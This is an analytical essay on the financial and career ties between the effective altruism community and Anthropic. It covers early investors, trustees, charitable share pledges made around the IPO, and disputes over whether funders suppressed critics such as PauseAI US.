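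The argument over Daniela Amodei shows how politeness can keep relevant evidence out of a discussion. One commenter quoted her 2017 wedding website, where the couple said they were both "excited about effective altruism". This was the strongest evidence in the discussion against the impression she had given Wired. Several people thought it was unfair to quote anyone's wedding website. Others replied that hundreds of guests could have read it, and that the public has an interest in her beliefs because she now helps run one of the most powerful companies in the world.

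The defenders of politeness had practical reasons. One of them, who had tried to fill leadership jobs at effective altruist organisations, said that several candidates had turned them down because they didn't want people picking over their personal lives on the Forum. He added that the movement recruits mainly from shy, awkward people, and would be badly hurt by losing everyone who hates scrutiny. Another commenter compared this to politics, where harsh scrutiny may be fair but also affects who is willing to run.

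Accusations about motives are also easy to make and nearly impossible to refute. Someone can say that Carlsmith joined Anthropic for excitement, or that Elmore attacks him for attention, and neither can prove otherwise. In the same discussion, Elmore told the reader who had defended Amodei and Askell that he had a history of making excuses for Anthropic. He was surprised, since he hardly ever wrote about the company, and asked whether she had confused him with somebody else. A forum without rules against such remarks would have more of them, and the people most willing to put up with them aren't necessarily those with the best judgement.

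The rules don't have to protect company staff as much as they sometimes do. A critic can point out that someone owns Anthropic shares, lives with an employee or has changed position since being hired, and can ask how they guard against bias, without claiming to know what they secretly want. The Forum's moderators already allow accusations of harm that come with some evidence. The rules mostly prohibit guesswork about character, which Elmore thinks is what gets through to people.

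## How far do money and careers explain the reactions?

Company announcements and the securities filing document close financial ties between effective altruism and Anthropic, from the first big investors to the staff who plan to give their shares away. It is harder to tell whether those ties affect what people say about the company, because people's motives are hidden. The ties could have an effect if funders refuse to fund critics, organisations keep quiet to avoid offending donors, or individuals hope for a job.

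### The early investors

People worried about AI risk led Anthropic's first two investment rounds. Anthropic (2021) announced that Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and major donor to work on existential risk, had led the first, of $124 million, and that Dustin Moskovitz had also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second, of $580 million, and Anthropic listed his associates Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh as investors too. According to Tallinn, FTX paid $500 million for non-voting shares. The administrators of FTX's bankruptcy have since sold them.

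Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, so their stake in Anthropic matters most to the rest of the community. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the couple moved the stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. They haven't disclosed which non-profit. If the non-profit makes grants, its budget will still depend on Anthropic's share price.

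Tallinn often hears that someone who fears AI shouldn't invest in it. He calls this a fair criticism, and says he hesitated because investing would signal approval. He discussed it with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky around that time. But he argues prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic without him. His giving also grows with his wealth, and AI shares make him richest in the futures where AI advances fastest, which is when he thinks his giving is most needed.

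This last argument is for ordinary hedging. The hedge works only if Tallinn can sell the shares in time, and he admitted that his policy does poorly if AI arrives very soon. He is probably right that Anthropic could have found the money elsewhere. But he conceded that pointing to "aligned" investors may have helped the company recruit its first staff, an advantage a venture capitalist couldn't have offered. Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong writer, turned down a chance to invest, partly because he didn't want to become biased in Anthropic's favour.

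### Who sits on the trust

Effective altruists were also prominent among the first members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up in 2023. According to The Information, Zach Robinson ran Effective Ventures US, the legal home of several of the movement's organisations, and Kanika Bahl ran the global health charity Evidence Action. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, had been a managing director of GiveWell. Paul Christiano had once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky.

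Only Shah is still a trustee. Anthropic thanked Bahl and Robinson for their work when it announced that the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was joining. The other trustees Anthropic has named are Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve. A fifth seat was vacant at the time of the listing, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

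Anthropic's trustees elect a majority of its board. The company's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed with regulators before selling shares to the public, describes them as "financially disinterested". But owning no shares is a rather narrow test of independence, because a trustee who owns none can still run a charity that would benefit from donations by people who do. Shah, for example, heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Anthropic's staff have promised billions to charity. There is no sign that this has influenced him.

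In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) was more worried about the trustees' expertise and power. He thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and noted that the founders could overrule it if the employees sided with them.

### What the share listing made available

Very little of the money that Anthropic's people have promised to charity could move on the day of the listing. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the main promises, and the table shows their value at the offer price of $83 a share. The two staff figures are based on TechCrunch's estimates.

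| Source | Promise | Value | When charities might receive it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million shares, which the company has already contributed | $70 billion | No timetable |
| Staff | Shares pledged through a company programme | $20 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match | One or three shares for each share that staff pledge | $46 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
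| The seven founders | 80% of their own shares | $112 billion | Up to a year after the listing before they can sell freely |

The founders' pledge is the largest and the least certain. The securities filing calls such pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided who will get the money.

About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its donation-matching programme. Longer-serving employees get a three-for-one match and newer ones get one-for-one. At the offer price, the staff's pledges and the match were worth about eight times what Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014, which Pollard puts at just over $8 billion. Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety, or even to effective altruist causes.

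Giving shares away can increase an employee's conflict of interest, because someone who cares only about malaria has at least as much reason to want a high share price as someone who wants to spend the money on themselves. An employee who pledges $1 million of shares at the best rate sends $4 million to charity, so a 10% fall in the share price costs the charities $400,000. From the close on the first day of trading to the close two sessions later, the price fell from $97.17 to $87.64. Based on TechCrunch's estimates, the staff's promised gifts lost about $7.6 billion in value, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving has directed in its history.

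A single employee's complaint will rarely change the price of a company as large as Anthropic, so money probably has little effect on everyday criticism. It would matter more if staff had to decide whether to back a treaty that stopped the company from training new models.

### Did Open Philanthropy protect Anthropic?

Holly Elmore has made the most specific claim that a funder shut out a critic. She says Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, turned her down in 2023, refused to fund PauseAI US "for political reasons", and was serving Anthropic's interests.

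The conflict of interest was real. Moskovitz still owned his Anthropic shares when Elmore applied, and Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president. A pause would have cost Anthropic a great deal of money. But only Elmore's account of the refusal has featured in the public dispute, and she inferred the motive later.

Open Philanthropy's disclosures can't settle how far money and careers explain the reactions. When it announced its grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed its staff's personal ties to the company, but it makes no announcement when it refuses a grant, so any ties behind a refusal stay undisclosed. Grant databases also leave out applicants who were refused. A rule that staff with conflicts of interest must step aside could cover refusals too, but outsiders could check it only if the foundation published who took part in each decision.

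Some of the foundation's other grants count against Elmore's theory. It is the main funder of Transformer, which has published an unflattering article on the field's insularity, and it has funded 80,000 Hours, which tells readers to avoid most kinds of job at AI companies. A funder that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to pay for either. However, neither campaigns to stop AI development. The foundation may tolerate criticism of Anthropic but refuse to pay for an attempt to halt Anthropic's work.

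Tallinn is a more useful comparison. He led Anthropic's first investment round, and he also seems to be helping to pay for a campaign to halt its work. Elmore has named the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a backer of PauseAI US, and Tallinn is a major donor to that fund. He doesn't choose the grants alone, because the fund combines the judgments of several evaluators, but a donor can evidently own part of Anthropic and let his money go to its opponents. We can't infer much about Karnofsky from this, since marriage is a closer tie than investment. The Future of Life Institute also supports PauseAI US, so Open Philanthropy couldn't have silenced Elmore by refusing to fund it.

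"Political reasons" could also mean concern about reputation or disagreement over policy. EA Forum members have pointed to signs that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, is wary of projects far from its own politics, especially ones that look right-wing. A funder that worries about its reputation could easily be wary of street protests too. That year, Karnofsky was publicly backing company safety policies as a compromise, and staff who agreed with him might have turned Elmore down even if nobody they knew had owned shares. She has good evidence of a conflict of interest, but hardly any that it decided her application.

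### Fear of offending donors

Organisations can censor themselves even when nobody threatens them. The best testimony predates Anthropic's wealth and concerns warnings about offending funders that Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp received in 2021. Karnofsky disowned those warnings, so such fear can apparently spread even if the funder does nothing to encourage it.

Some EA Forum users expect donations from Anthropic's staff to have a similar effect, even if everyone involved is honest. Groups that test models or improve alignment techniques suit a company that plans to keep building AI, so its employees are likely to give them money, and to give much less to groups that want Anthropic to stop. The first kind will grow faster, and the field will become less critical of Anthropic even if no organisation changes its position.

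This is a prediction, and most of the money can't move yet. So far the large organisations have spoken openly. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risks the company was taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that more than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates and winners of the Fields Medal. METR, which relies on Anthropic for access to its models, criticised one of the company's risk reports the same month. But a small charity, unlike a Nobel laureate, might need a grant from an Anthropic engineer. If it said nothing, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was afraid to criticise Anthropic or had no complaint.

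Anthropic already funds some advocates of regulation. Canelakes reports that the company gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Unlike a pause, though, safeguards are compatible with Anthropic's plans.

The new donors could even make critics safer. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. A critic who offends a single dominant foundation may have no other funder to turn to, whereas some 2,600 employees who give separately are unlikely to agree on whom to punish. According to Axios, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI want training to stop, and they might give to the campaigners. But all of Anthropic's donors hold the same shares, which weakens this hope.

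### Hoping for a job

Anthropic employs so many people from these communities that a critic of the company may be criticizing a future boss. Karnofsky now works there, and Joe Carlsmith went there straight from Open Philanthropy. A grant-maker who might want a job at Anthropic one day has a reason to soften any criticism of it years before applying.

There is little direct evidence that people withhold criticism to get hired, though anyone who did would have no reason to admit it. The student who asked on the EA Forum about shaming AI researchers suspected that this happens, and Carlsmith conceded that gathering so much talent at one company discourages criticism, but neither identified anyone who had done it. Carlsmith didn't lose the job over his own frankness, but someone applying for a first job may not want to test whether Anthropic would be as tolerant of them.

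The wish to be hired can also make people sound more like effective altruists. In *Effective Altruism's big payday*, Stock (2026) describes a former employee who recalled being asked in his job interview whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He said yes, without knowing whether the offer depended on it, and resigned before he received any shares. Anthropic still encourages new hires to pledge part of their equity, according to Shultz (2026) in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*. The staff's pledges therefore may not show how many of them believe in the movement.

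Unvested shares give employees a reason to stay, though Jacob Coxon left and gave his up. Another employee, who joined Anthropic in 2021, says he has written a list of what would make him quit and has promised himself not to count his pay or his pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep silent. This is a sensible precaution, but he has published only part of the list, so nobody else can hold him to the rest.

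### Is the movement too tied to the industry?

*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), published the day Anthropic's shares began trading, argues that effective altruists have become entangled with AI companies and are too willing to let AI inherit the future. Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead.

The investments, the pledges and the movement of staff support Williams's claim about closeness. But when he says "too tied to stop it", he treats effective altruism as a single body that must act together. Elmore came out of this movement, and in Denkenberger's small poll of Forum users, 39% wanted an immediate pause or wanted AGI never to be built. Williams has a stronger case if he means the people with the most money and influence, though Tallinn is an exception.

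His complaint about handing the future to AI is separate because it concerns beliefs. A member who hopes that AI will eventually inherit the future would oppose a permanent ban even if they owned no shares, and stricter rules on conflicts of interest wouldn't change their mind.

Jacob Davis makes a different financial argument in the Jacobin article *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), which is that effective altruism has become a way to pay for "a self-selecting, insular subculture" around the tech industry. Citing a public database of grants, he writes that Coefficient Giving spent roughly $840 million in 2025, with nearly $490 million going to long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development.

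On those figures, 58% of the money went to long-term risks and 18% to global health. This supports his claim that priorities have shifted, at least for 2025. The balance may already be changing, because in July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion. That commitment may cover several years, so it isn't directly comparable to the $150 million.

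The figures sort grants by cause, not by recipient, so they don't support Davis's conclusion that the movement is funding itself. Most research money in any field goes to the people who work in it. Physics grants, for example, mostly go to physicists. Davis would need to show how much money went to people with close personal ties to the grant-makers, and whether equally good outsiders had applied. In a community this small, the amount that went to people with close ties might well be high.

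Davis also argues that AI safety is no longer neglected, because Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing. He confuses money for building AI with money for making it safe. Investors who buy Anthropic's shares are mostly paying for computers and products, and an effective altruist could say that this makes safety work outside the companies more neglected. His stronger point is that safety research often makes AI more capable. A funder who agreed with that, and with his claim that nobody has a workable technical plan for safe AI, would have a reason to fund campaigns like Elmore's.

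### What would settle more?

Suppose somebody checked every AI safety organisation and found that those with money from Anthropic's investors or staff criticised the company half as often as the others. The money might have silenced them, but donors might equally have chosen organisations that already shared their views, or people who think well of Anthropic might be more likely both to work on the problems its staff care about and to ask its staff for money.

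Comparing what organisations say before and after they receive money would help to separate these explanations. Suppose 10 of 50 funded organisations criticised Anthropic beforehand. If 10 still do afterwards, the money hasn't silenced them on balance. If only four do, while critics elsewhere carry on as before, it probably has. Most of the staff's donations can't begin until spring 2027, so a researcher could still record what each organisation says about Anthropic now and check again a year or two later. This would miss the effect on any organisations that have already softened their criticism in the hope of a donation.

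Some facts would be easy to publish. Moskovitz and Tuna could name the non-profit that holds their Anthropic shares and say who controls it. Organisations that assess AI companies could report how much of their income comes from those companies' staff. This would be harder, because many employees will give through donor-advised funds, which let a donor set money aside and recommend grants later, often without the recipient learning the donor's name. Coefficient Giving could publish the number of pause campaigners it has turned down, its general reasons, and whether anyone with ties to Anthropic took part. Elmore could publish the replies she got from Open Philanthropy in 2023, if she still has them.
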